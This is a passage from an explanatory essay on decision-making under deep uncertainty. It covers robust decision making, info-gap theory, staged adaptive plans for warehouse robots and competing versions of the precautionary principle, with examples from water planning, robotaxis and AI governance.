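Working backwards from failure also reduces what the experts have to know. Helgeson describes a simplified study of Boston's reservoirs, in which the goal was at least a 95% chance of meeting demand in any year. The analysts worked out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would make the existing reservoirs miss that goal. Climate scientists then only had to judge whether the future climate would be one of those combinations. The drawback is that this judgment doesn't distinguish a slight shortfall from a disastrous one.

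### Looking for what would break the fence

The fenced zone is simple enough to test by hand. Suppose the main danger is that somebody enters it to clear a jam while the robots still have power. The company is unsure about three quantities, so its assessors pick a good, a middle and a bad value for each.

| Assumption | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries per year | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
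| Chance that the robots have power during an entry | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that such a live entry causes a serious injury | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

Multiplying the three assumed values gives the expected number of serious injuries a year, which ranges from 0.00003 to 30 across the 27 combinations. If the company's goal is no more than one serious injury every 20 years, the plan fails in 10 of them. It fails whenever at least two of the values are bad, or when one is bad and the other two are middling.

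These values may also worsen together. If a software update made the robots jam more often, staff would have to go in more often, and staff who have to go in a hundred times a day are more likely to prop the gate open.

The company can now revise the plan. One fix is a key that cuts the power when someone removes it from the control panel to carry inside. If the key holds the chance of a live entry at 1 in 10,000, the plan fails in 3 of the 27 cases. Another fix is to shut the zone and fix the cause of the jams whenever entries exceed ten a day, or about 3,000 a year. With this limit alone, the plan fails in 7 cases, and with both fixes it fails in none. But the key slows every entry, and the limit could leave the robots idle in the busiest weeks, so the company might reasonably use only the key.

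A plan with no failures has survived only the 27 cases somebody thought to include. It still depends on assumptions outside the model, and any of these could break it:

- Robots, falling loads and battery fires stay inside the fence.
- Cutting the power makes the arm safe, so that a raised arm does not drop.
- Somebody can reach and free a trapped person in time.
- Carrying goods to and from the fence does not injure more people than the robots spare.

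The last is especially easy to miss, because a back injury at the fence would go into the records as an ordinary lifting injury.

### A water agency's plan

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing region of Southern California. Its 2005 plan was to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, and it did not account for climate change. In 2007, RAND tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about climate, costs and how well the agency would carry out the plan. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate. Lempert and colleagues report that the plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

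RAND varied six uncertain factors. Costs were high when three of them combined: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the region's aquifers, and a larger than expected effect of climate on imported water. If any one of the three did not happen, the plan would do reasonably well.

RAND then tested a version of the plan with the same first steps. Every five years, the agency would check the gap between projected supply and demand, and it would take corrective action if the gap passed a preset threshold. This change alone cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and stored more water from wet years, and that version failed in 25 cases. Making every improvement at once would have removed almost all the failures, but it would have been harder to carry out.

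These results come from the team that did the study. They count simulated cases, so 25 out of 200 does not mean a 12.5% chance of failure. They also depend on the assumption that the agency would notice the gap and act on it. That seems reasonable for water, because a shortage of this kind builds up over years, but a robot fault may give no such warning.

RAND also used the method when Congress was deciding whether to renew federal terrorism insurance. Of 17 uncertain factors, two had the most effect on whether the programme would save taxpayers money: the chance of an attack causing losses above $40 billion, and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. Two government bodies had estimated that the programme would cost money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay those owners nothing. With almost any other level of payment, they would have found that it saved money.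 The method was useful here mainly because it exposed that assumption, which few people would have defended.

The use of this method for AI is at an early stage. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot for governments based on the same principles. The researchers built scenarios for four kinds of AI crisis, including loss of control and AI-enabled biological attacks, then rated how much various government capabilities would help in each. Most of the decision rules they tried produced nearly the same ranking of capabilities. If that result holds, a government could start preparing before choosing a rule. However, the researchers assigned the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and they treat the ranking as tentative. Ziosi and colleagues say that the method's suitability for the most advanced AI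 systems remains largely untested. Neither work covers robots working among people.

### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for cases where people have a best estimate but cannot say how wrong it might be. His paper *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* centers on how wrong a model can be before an acceptable outcome is no longer guaranteed. To work this out, a company needs a model, a best estimate, and a minimum result it can accept.

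In the earlier example, the expected value in millions of pounds is 8.4 − 50p for the open floor and 5.6 − 12p for the fenced zone, where p is the probability of a fleet-wide failure. Suppose the best estimate of p is 0.02 and the company needs an expected value of at least r million pounds. The largest acceptable p is then (8.4 − r)/50 for the open floor and (5.6 − r)/12 for the fenced zone. Subtracting 0.02 from each gives how far p can exceed the estimate before that option's expected value falls below r.

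| Least the company can accept, £ million | Open floor | Fenced zone | No deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 | Any error |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.36 | Cannot meet it |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.20 | Cannot meet it |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Cannot meet it |
| 6 | 0.03 | Cannot meet it at the best estimate | Cannot meet it |

If the company needs £1 million, the fenced zone can tolerate nearly three times as large an error in the estimate as the open floor can. If it needs more than about £4.7 million, the open floor tolerates the larger error. Ben-Haim regards such reversals as a general feature of decisions under uncertainty, because the right choice depends on what the decision-maker needs. If the company chose the option worth more at the estimate of p = 0.02, it would pick the open floor however much it needed, because the open floor is worth £7.4 million and the fenced zone £5.4 million.

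This gives a lot of power to whoever sets the requirement. A manager who requires the project to earn £5 million has more or less chosen the open floor, and the staff bear the extra danger. The company should therefore fix the requirement before anyone sees the table, and be able to explain what would go wrong if the project earned less. It could also set a separate limit on injuries that no amount of saved labour can offset.

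Analysts can also calculate how far the estimate would have to be wrong, in the favourable direction, for an option to do much better than expected. The open floor would be worth £8 million if p were 0.008, only slightly below the estimate, while the fenced zone could not be worth that much at any p. Ben-Haim suggests using this to choose between equally robust options, and notes that people who work on technological safety mostly focus on avoiding unacceptable outcomes.

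Ben-Haim also argues that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed, even though nobody has used probabilities to find it. This is true of the warehouse if the requirement is £1 million. The open floor is acceptable up to p = 0.148 and the fenced zone up to p = 0.383, so the fenced zone is at least as likely to meet the requirement, whatever anyone believes about p. Ben-Haim does not claim that this always holds. The supporting evidence comes from foraging animals and financial markets, where competition eliminates bad bets, but animals and traders make those bets repeatedly. A company has much less chance to learn from a rare failure that affects its whole fleet.

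### Is the estimate worth starting from?

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich raised the best-known objection to info-gap theory, which he called "voodoo decision making". The analysis starts from a best estimate and works outwards, so the result describes only conditions close to that estimate. Under deep uncertainty the estimate may be badly wrong, in which case the result doesn't describe the conditions a plan will actually face.

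Ben-Haim replies that asking how much error an option can tolerate is useful precisely when nobody knows the largest possible error. The company should trust an option only near the estimate if it can tolerate only a small error, but can trust it over a wide range if it can tolerate a very large one, in which case the result is no longer local. Ben-Haim lets the analyst judge what counts as large.

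In the warehouse, the ranking doesn't depend on the estimate, because only one quantity is uncertain. The limits of 0.148 and 0.383 stay the same if the best estimate moves from 0.02 to 0.1. But suppose two quantities are uncertain, and one fence layout fails only if the chance of a software fault is above 0.15, while another fails only if the chance of a gate failure is above 0.15. With estimates of 0.02 for the software and 0.10 for the gate, the first layout tolerates an error of 0.13 and the second an error of 0.05. Swapping the two estimates would reverse the ranking, so Sniedovich's objection is serious in cases like this.

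Ben-Haim's reply also leaves the company to decide whether 0.13 is a large error, which is hard without some idea of the plausible range. The warehouse's assessors had put p between 0.01 and 0.2. The open floor's limit is inside that range and the fenced zone's limit is well outside it, which seems more informative than how far either limit is from 0.02. A company that cannot defend any range can still use info-gap theory to find out which errors would matter, but it cannot use the theory to show that it is safe from them.

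### Why "good enough", and how many futures?

Both methods favour an option that does well enough in many conditions over one that does best in a few. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) calls this robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) raises two difficulties with it.

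One problem is that comparing options by how many circumstances they survive may implicitly assign probabilities to those circumstances. Counting cases in the fence test gives each of the 27 the same weight. If the assessors added a fourth value for live entries, 1 in 100,000, the original plan would fail in 10 of 36 cases instead of 10 of 27. Its failure rate would drop from 37% to 28% without any new evidence, the same weakness that equal weights had.

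Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible defence for analysts who count probability distributions instead of futures. If the evidence is too vague for any distribution to be the correct one, then counting how many distributions favour a plan is not the same as saying how likely each is to be true. But they point out that users of robust decision making often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct distribution exists. The defence also fails for analysts who count futures, since exactly one future will happen.

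This problem matters less if the company treats the failures as a list of things to fix. Whether a particular combination of values makes the fence fail doesn't depend on how many other combinations the assessors consider. The comparison between the fenced zone and the open floor at £1 million doesn't depend on that number either, because one option succeeds in every scenario where the other does. Counting scenarios becomes dangerous when a supplier advertises that its robots are safe in 95% of them.

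The other difficulty is explaining why "good enough" should be the standard. An older rule, Starr's domain criterion, picks the option that is best under the largest share of the probabilities considered. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this rule to an election in which each voter names one favourite, so similar candidates can split the vote. They compare robust satisficing to an election in which voters approve every candidate they find acceptable.

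This could happen in the warehouse. If every p from 0.01 to 0.2 counts equally, the fenced zone is best over about 66% of the range and the open floor over 34%. If the company instead considers three almost identical fence layouts, each slightly better than the others over a third of the fence's share, each is best over only 22% of the range, so the open floor ranks first. Approval avoids this because, with a requirement of £1 million, all three layouts are acceptable over the whole range and the open floor over 73% of it.

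The argument works only if the standard for "good enough" is fixed. Robust decision making often counts a plan as good enough if its regret is small, but regret can change when somebody adds an option. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer an absolute threshold, partly because a catastrophe is still a catastrophe when every alternative was just as bad. An absolute threshold seems right for injuries. They accept that other voting methods might do even better, and that there is little evidence on whether these methods improve long-term decisions, because the results won't be known for decades. A company with robots could start collecting such evidence within a few years.

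### What waiting is worth

The water agency gained most from agreeing in advance to change its plan. Such an adaptive plan has a first step, signals to watch, a trigger for each signal, and an action to take when the signal reaches its trigger. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends that regulators be able to act early, scale up what they do, and respond quickly as conditions change.

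Starting with a small, reversible step lets the company learn before it commits. Suppose the contract lasts five years, the benefits and dangers are spread evenly over those years, and p is either 0.01 or 0.2. Suppose also that one year in the fenced zone would reveal which value is correct.

| Expected value, £ million | p = 0.01 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor from the start | 7.9 | −1.6 |
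| Fenced zone throughout | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Fenced for a year, then open only if p is 0.01 | 7.4 | 3.2 |

Waiting a year costs about £0.5 million if the robots turn out to be safe and saves £4.8 million if they don't. Waiting has a higher expected value than opening the floor at once if the chance that p is 0.2 is above about 9%, and it is never worse than keeping the fence permanently.

The weak point is the assumption that a year would reveal p. A 20% chance of a fleet-wide failure over five years is only about 4% in any one year. The chance of getting through the first year without a failure is therefore about 96% if p is 0.2 and 99.8% if p is 0.01, so a year without a failure barely distinguishes the two values. The company can instead look for indirect evidence, such as whether the supplier really tries each update on one robot first and whether the robots still pass their tests afterwards.

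Waiting is also useful only if the company can still change course. If it sells its forklifts and lays off their drivers during the first quiet year, withdrawing the robots will cost much more, and managers will have a reason to explain away warning signs.

### A plan for the robots

The company could write its plan as four stages. The thresholds below are invented, and a real company would have to set its own with its staff.

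| Stage | How the robots run | What allows the next stage | What sends them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dummies only | In the fenced zone, with nobody inside | 3,000 varied encounters with dummies and no contact above the force limit | Any contact above the limit keeps them here until engineers find the cause |
| 2. Fenced zone | People enter only with the power off | 3,000 entries in a row with the power off, and a successful rescue drill on every shift | Two live entries in three months, or more than ten entries a day averaged over a week |
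| 3. One shared aisle | Four robots, slowed down and carrying light loads, among trained staff who have agreed to take part | Evidence that p is below 0.074 | Any injury beyond first aid, any contact above the force limit, or three near misses in a week |
| 4. Open floor | All twenty robots | None | The same triggers as stage 3 |

By the rule for trials without failures, 3,000 clean encounters would put the chance of a forceful contact below about 1 in 1,000 per encounter. The fleet of twenty robots would need 30 hours to reach that number, at five encounters an hour for each robot. The estimate means little unless the encounters differ from one another, because robots with the same software will probably make the same mistake. The supplier's updates go to one robot first, and each updated robot returns to stage 1 until it has repeated the test.

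A trigger should go off only when something is wrong. With ten entries a day, the zone has about 750 entries in three months. If one in 100 is live, a trigger set at two live entries will go off in 99.5% of such periods. If only one in 10,000 is live, it will go off in about 0.3% of them. The trigger is much less reliable between these rates. At one in 1,000, it goes off only 17% of the time. It also depends on an accurate count. A gate switch records nothing if someone has taped it down, so the company should compare the number of jams with the number of times someone removed the key.

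Triggers based on counts are also harder to dispute. Mengesha and colleagues note that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block action altogether. "Two live entries in three months" leaves less to argue about than "a significant deterioration in safety". Writing the triggers down also guards against the company changing its mind at each review, which was the main problem with applying the worst-case rule in stages.

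Anyone on the floor may halt the robots, without giving a reason and without penalty if the alarm was false. The halt must put the robots in the safe position the company has already worked out, since a robot that freezes in place can keep a worker pinned. The supplier may also halt them remotely. Only the safety manager and a representative chosen by the staff, acting together, may restart the robots after a trigger or move them to the next stage. The site manager, who is responsible for output, may slow the plan but not speed it up.

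The plan may well never reach stage 4. Showing from a clean record alone that p is below 0.074 would take about 40 comparable fleets, and the company has one. It should work out now whether stage 2 or 3 would be worth keeping permanently, so that nobody feels obliged to go further.

### When waiting teaches nothing

A longer trial behind the fence will not reveal a hazard that appears only when people are present. Staff may learn that a robot always stops for them and begin to step in front of it without looking. Somebody may crouch to tie a shoelace, or try to help a robot by steadying its load. Dummies do these things only if a tester has thought of them. For such hazards, the trial has produced no hours of exposure, and the 3/n rule gives no limit when n is zero. A second year behind the fence would not change this, and staff would go on lifting boxes in the meantime.

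If the company waits for other sites to expose their workers first, the records it uses may come from sites with different staff and layouts, and if every buyer waited, there would be no records. Ben-Haim quotes John Locke on a man who would "sit still and perish, because he had no wings to fly" to warn against this sort of paralysis.

Stage 3 is meant to introduce people to the robots while a mistake is likely to cause only a bruise. Within a few months it could show how often staff step in front of a moving robot or reach under its load. It would show far less about rare and severe injuries. Four robots running for 4,000 hours each would give 16,000 hours, and that many hours without a serious injury would be consistent with a rate of up to 19 per 100,000 hours. The supplier could already show a much tighter limit of 1.5. People may also behave differently around a slow robot than around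 a fast one.

The triggers in stage 3 are therefore more useful for deciding when to stop the plan than for deciding when to take the next step. One forceful contact is enough reason to halt, but a year without any doesn't justify removing the speed limit. If an update could make every robot swing its arm into a crowded walkway within the same minute, the first sign of a problem would be the injuries. Installing updates one robot at a time lets somebody catch some of these failures before they affect every robot. For the rest, the company has to limit the damage in advance or keep people out of the robots' reach.

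## When precaution is justified and what it requires

Fencing off the robots reduces the company's labour savings every day, and the fleet-wide failure it guards against may never happen. People who would fence them off anyway often appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against a serious threat. Hardly anyone objects to the principle in that form, but applying it leads to disputes over how serious the threat must be, how much evidence is enough, and what to do.

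### Harm, evidence and action

The precautionary principle appeals to people partly because of past mistakes. Regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos before anyone had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time someone had, it was often too late to prevent the damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, which gives this example, finds that most versions of the principle share three elements: a possible harm, uncertainty about it, and a precautionary action. The versions below define these elements differently. The third version comes from the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000).

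| Version | Harm feared | Evidence that triggers action | Action required |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Adverse effects on nature | Nobody fully understands the possible effects | The activity should not go ahead |
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, even without full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
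| European Commission, 2000 | Dangerous effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health | Reasonable grounds for concern, after a scientific evaluation that cannot settle the risk | Decide whether to act, and keep any measure proportionate and open to review |
| Wingspread statement, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if science has not fully established cause and effect | Take precautions, and make the proposer bear the burden of proof |

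The Rio wording is the mildest. It rules out a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay, but a government can still reject a measure that costs too much for what it achieves. The Wingspread statement, written by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at a conference in the United States, drops both the requirement that the damage be serious and the limit on cost.

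Under the Commission's guidelines, officials should first obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, including minority opinions held by credible scientists. Their measures must not aim at zero risk, which rarely exists. A ban is sometimes the only possible response, but it may be excessive in other cases, and officials may also fund research, warn the public or decide to do nothing. They must compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting with those of not acting, giving health more weight than economic considerations. Measures stay in place as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on people, so their duration depends on progress in research rather than a fixed end date.

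The Commission also wants precautions to be comparable with those already used against similar, better-understood dangers. A fence around the warehouse robots meets that standard, since factories have long fenced off industrial robots.

When the burden of proof is on the proposer, they must meet a set standard of evidence before starting, but they don't have to prove absolute safety. Otherwise, an opponent must meet a standard of evidence to stop the activity. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the EU's position, explains that consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. For other products, the authorities may shift the burden to the producer case by case.

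Who bears the burden of proof also affects what people find out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a company has a reason to gather information if it must show its product is safe, but may prefer not to if the product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise. The supplier of the warehouse robots knows far more about its controller than the staff will, so it seems right that the supplier should produce the evidence for opening the floor.

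A precaution can also be justified by weaker evidence than a scientific finding requires. Scientists mostly guard against false alarms, because a false claim distorts later work. A regulator who wrongly believes that a substance is safe may cause deaths, and so has reason to worry more about missed dangers. To guard against these, toxicologists usually set the limit for people by dividing the dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100. This factor is a default, not a belief about any particular chemical, and they can replace it when they know more.

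### The British regulator's test

HSE states more exactly when to stop relying on ordinary risk assessment. Its policy is to invoke the precautionary principle when two conditions hold:

1. There is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote. The reason may come from empirical evidence or from a plausible causal hypothesis.
2. The information about consequences and likelihood is so uncertain that assessors cannot evaluate the suspected outcomes with enough confidence to continue the assessment.

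Somebody can show good reason in two ways, neither of which requires a probability. One is to point out that the activity resembles others known to carry a substantial risk. The other is to give a sound theoretical explanation of how the harm would occur, with peer review if necessary. The principle's second condition excludes familiar dangers such as forklifts, whose risks OSHA could calculate.

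When both conditions hold, HSE replaces the missing estimates with credible scenarios. Assessors describe how the hazard could lead to harm and make assumptions about its consequences and likelihood. The scenarios range from a "most likely" worst case to a "worst case possible", and assessors move towards the second as uncertainty grows. If a chemical might cause cancer, for example, they assume that exposure does cause it, and very strict controls follow. Holmes gives a similar example in *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*. For work with genetically modified organisms, assessors assume a very high degree of risk.

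The controls become stricter as uncertainty grows, particularly if the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations. If the benefits cannot justify the risk, HSE considers a ban. It also checks whether a precaution would create a new danger, as when a ban on one solvent leads people to use a more hazardous one. Holmes, an HSE official writing in a personal capacity, warns against unrealistic worst cases.

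HSE wrote this policy for its own decisions as a regulator, which cover more than one employer's site. It welcomes companies copying the approach, provided they allow for that difference.

### Two fears about the same robots

Suppose the warehouse company applies the test to two fears. One is a fleet-wide failure on the open floor. The other, raised by an employee, is that years of working near machines with learned controllers might cause some illness. Nobody has reported such an illness or can describe how it would arise.

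The fleet-wide failure meets the first condition. One bad update could make all twenty robots swing heavy arms at the people near them, and every step in this causal account is familiar from other software and machines. The second condition also holds, because the choice between the floor and the fence depends on where in the assessors' range the probability of such a failure falls.

The company therefore needs credible scenarios. For the most likely worst case, it can reuse the underwriters' scenario, in which robots misread the floor markings after an update and injure five people. In the worst possible case, forty people are on the floor during a shift change and each of the twenty robots hits one of them at full speed.

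The two scenarios call for different precautions. Staggered updates would probably catch a fault that appears immediately, but not one that appears only in low winter sun. A controller with the second fault could pass every test in August and be running in all twenty robots by December. Parking the robots during shift changes would protect people from both faults at the most crowded time of day, and a fence would protect them at all times. Because the uncertainty is large and a crushed chest is irreversible, HSE's approach suggests planning for the second scenario.

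The suspected illness fails the first condition because there are no cases, no similar activity known to cause such an illness, and no explanation that a reviewer could examine. Its possible severity doesn't change this, because people can imagine a terrible outcome for almost anything. The company can still ask its occupational health service to record unexplained complaints. HSE does not treat an absence of evidence of risk as evidence of no risk, although it allows that a persistent absence after a thorough search may be informative. A cluster of similar complaints would be empirical evidence, and the company would have to apply the test again.

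The test has weaknesses. A determined critic, or a competitor of the supplier, can construct a causal story for many harms, and peer review is a slow way to find out which stories are sound. The test also does nothing about a hazard nobody has suggested. But it separates the two fears without requiring an estimate of how likely either is, which is useful because nobody can make one.

### The objection that every option is dangerous

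Fencing off robots protects people from them but leaves people lifting boxes, which can also injure them. This kind of conflict is central to *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002), a well-known critique of the precautionary principle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the principle, including the one in the Rio Declaration. He objects to a strong version that calls for regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this version gives no guidance because it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

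Regulation may remove a benefit that would have saved lives, as when long testing keeps a useful drug from patients. It may also expose people to a different danger. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. If stricter arsenic limits make public water expensive, some households may switch to private wells with more arsenic.

The cost of regulation may also lead to deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites, without endorsing, estimates of one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million in regulatory costs. The proposed US limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year, which at $15 million per death would cause about 13 deaths a year. The limit might have saved as few as six lives a year, or more than 100. Someone determined to avoid any possible increase in deaths could therefore neither adopt the limit nor reject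 it.

Sunstein argues that people find the precautionary principle helpful because they notice only some of the dangers. They feel losses more than missed gains, trust what seems natural, and worry about whatever comes easily to mind. In the warehouse, the news would report a robot crushing someone but not a few extra back injuries from carrying goods to the fence. Sunstein's objection counts heavily against anyone who applies the strong version of the principle to only one option. It counts less against the Commission's guidelines or HSE's policy, which require officials to examine the dangers of the precaution as well.

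### What waiting for better cars might cost

Self-driving cars make the problem harder because many people may die whether the cars are released early or held back. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared releasing the cars when they were slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they were nearly perfect. They modelled 500 possible futures. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of them, and in the long term in all of them.

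| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety on release, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars account for 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release example, releasing the cars early saves 520,000 more lives than releasing them late, mainly because the safer, later cars become common sooner. The cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, and the imperfect cars of the first fifteen years account for few of the lives saved. If the cars' share of driving grows linearly, the early fleet will have done the equivalent of 25 years of all US driving by 2070, with only about two of them before 2035. The late fleet will have done the equivalent of 12.

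The result therefore depends on the assumption that a 20-year delay in sales leads to a long delay in widespread use. It also depends on assumptions about how quickly the cars spread, how safe they are at first and how fast they improve. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that users supply these and other main inputs. The model calculates what follows from the inputs but does not predict them. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* adds that the model leaves out attacks by hackers, who could turn many cars into weapons at once.

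The researchers also worried that one bad crash could turn the public against the cars and stop the industry. Kalra thought the right policy probably lay somewhere between the two. (Kalra's husband was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles. RAND disclosed this, and stated that neither he nor the company had influenced the work.)

The model's most important assumption for a safety decision is that the cars are already 10% safer when they go on sale. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to establish this. She and Paddock had earlier calculated that test cars would have to drive more than 275 million miles without a death. So the model shows the harm a delay would cause if the cars are safe enough, but a regulator in 2017 could not tell whether they were.

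Waymo began with small fleets in a few places, an approach that matches neither example. Its record supports the view that waiting for perfection would have led to more deaths, at least in the cities where the cars run. It does not show that selling less mature cars across the country in 2020 would have been safe.

### Gardiner's conditions for choosing by the worst case

One reply to Sunstein is to restrict the principle to cases where it makes sense. Stephen Gardiner, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, would choose by the best worst result, as maximin does, only under the four conditions that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists:

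- Nobody knows the likelihoods of the outcomes, or such knowledge is extremely insecure.
- Those deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

For the warehouse, these conditions support a more sensible answer than maximin alone. They can justify rejecting the open floor, which saves labour but could maim several people in a realistic failure. They do not justify rejecting the fence, because its worst result is mainly a financial loss, and a company that could survive that loss would find it hard to call it unacceptable.

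For robotaxis in 2017, the first condition held but the second did not. Waiting guaranteed only that human drivers would go on killing tens of thousands of people a year. The possible gain above that minimum was many lives saved, and few people would say they cared little about that. Gardiner's principle therefore does not apply, which avoids Sunstein's paralysis, but a regulator who relied on it would need some other way to decide.

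Not everyone accepts that these conditions capture what people mean by precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of precautions used in navigation fit people's intuitions better, and that these practices are too different to rank from weak to strong. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) questions the first condition, arguing that a better reason for precaution is risk-avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. If that is right, learning that the chance of a fleet-wide failure was exactly 0.05 would not by itself remove the case for the fence.

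### Steel's test of consistency

The philosopher Daniel Steel keeps the precautionary principle general but limits how people may fill in its three parts. A usable version has the form "if this harm is possible, given this much evidence, take this precaution". Uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat, and the three parts must be in proportion to one another. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* explains that proportionality requires a version to be consistent, meaning that it may not recommend a precaution that it also recommends against, and efficient, meaning that it must prefer less costly precautions.

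To construct a version of the precautionary principle, a regulator first chooses a safety target and treats any failure to meet it as the harm. The regulator then chooses the least demanding standard of evidence that still leads to consistent advice.

The warehouse could adopt this version: "If there is a plausible way for one fault to injure several people seriously, keep people out of the machines' reach." This rules out the open floor but allows the fence, because injuries from lifting happen to one person at a time and have no common cause. Refusing the robots would also satisfy the rule, but the fence is more efficient because it protects people from the shared fault and still saves some labour.

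A precautionary rule for robotaxis is harder to write. If the regulator forbids any policy that could plausibly lead to thousands of deaths, it must forbid early release, because a fault or an attack could affect a large fleet at once. It must also forbid delay, which could lead to thousands of deaths according to RAND's model. The rule therefore fails the consistency requirement, which is Sunstein's objection in another form.

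In 2017 there was little more than a plausible account of either danger, so the regulator would do better to limit the number of cars than to forbid them or ask for stronger evidence. At the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet that did one ten-thousandth of US driving would cover about 340 million miles a year. It would be involved in about four deaths a year if it were as deadly as human drivers, and seven or eight if it were twice as deadly. Even in the second case, the limit would keep the extra deaths from ordinary crashes to about four a year while the regulator learned how safe the cars were. It would also reduce the harm that a shared fault or an attacker could cause.

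Even this precaution could reduce the number of lives saved by 2070. If a three-year limit delayed the whole spread of the cars by three years, the straight-line calculation implies a drop of about 12%, or roughly 130,000 lives. The regulator could reduce that loss by letting the fleet grow as soon as the evidence justified it.

The regulator could also make this version of the principle consistent by counting only deaths that happen in a single event, but this would ignore the deaths from delay, which are spread over decades. Steel's requirements rule out a principle that contradicts itself, but they don't prevent a regulator from defining harm to exclude deaths that complicate its decision. The people affected should therefore be able to see and dispute the definition.

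### Catastrophes and mere possibilities

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) later defended a limited form of precaution, arguing that precautions against the worst case make sense when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians may delay without good reason when the costs of a precaution come now and the benefits much later. And nobody can assign a probability to some dangers.

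For robotaxis, this principle would shift the focus to events that could affect thousands of cars together, such as an attack or a bad update, and away from ordinary crashes. It would support security rules and staged updates, neither of which requires a 20-year wait. The argument about politicians counts against delay, because an early fleet's crashes would happen immediately, while most of the lives saved would come decades later. It is less clear whether half a million deaths spread over 50 years count as a catastrophe under this principle. If they do, it has the same problem as the strong version.

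The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that taking a precaution means avoiding the worst case. His example is a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and it would harm the animals that drink there. Hansson gives the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to the animals −5. The worst result of treatment is −17, with a dead lake and sick animals, and the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Someone following maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, would therefore leave the lake alone. Someone following minimax regret would treat it, because the largest regret, measured as the shortfall from the better choice in hindsight, is 5 with treatment and 7 without.

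The decision in 2017 about whether to release the new cars had the same structure. In the worst case after release, people would keep dying in ordinary crashes and the new cars would kill others as well, so Hansson's reading favours waiting. Minimax regret, however, favours release if enough lives are at stake. Two careful people who agree on every number in the table can therefore disagree about which option is the cautious one.

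Hansson also considers dangers whose only supporting argument is that nobody can rule them out. If a mere possibility were enough to stop an activity, it would also be enough to stop the precaution, since any precaution might conceivably lead to disaster. Hansson advises looking for the opposite possibility and comparing the grounds for each. If the grounds for the opposite possibility are no weaker, the two cancel out.

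Robotaxis might, for example, leave a city unable to evacuate because people have forgotten how to drive, but they might also evacuate people who never learned. Without more evidence for either possibility, neither should affect the decision. The risk of a fault shared by the whole fleet doesn't cancel out in this way, because there is a specific account of how such a fault would hurt people and no comparable account of how one would protect them. The deaths from delaying release don't cancel out either, because the estimate of them uses a well-measured rate of human crashes, although the share that the cars would prevent was a guess in 2017. The decision therefore still involves a conflict between these two risks, and a limited release still seems the best answer.

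### The dispute over AI

The strongest legal claim for precaution about AI concerns human extinction. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce this risk. They hold that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law, so states cannot use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. They then apply the principle to the right to life in human rights law, which they say requires states to act in advance against threats to life.

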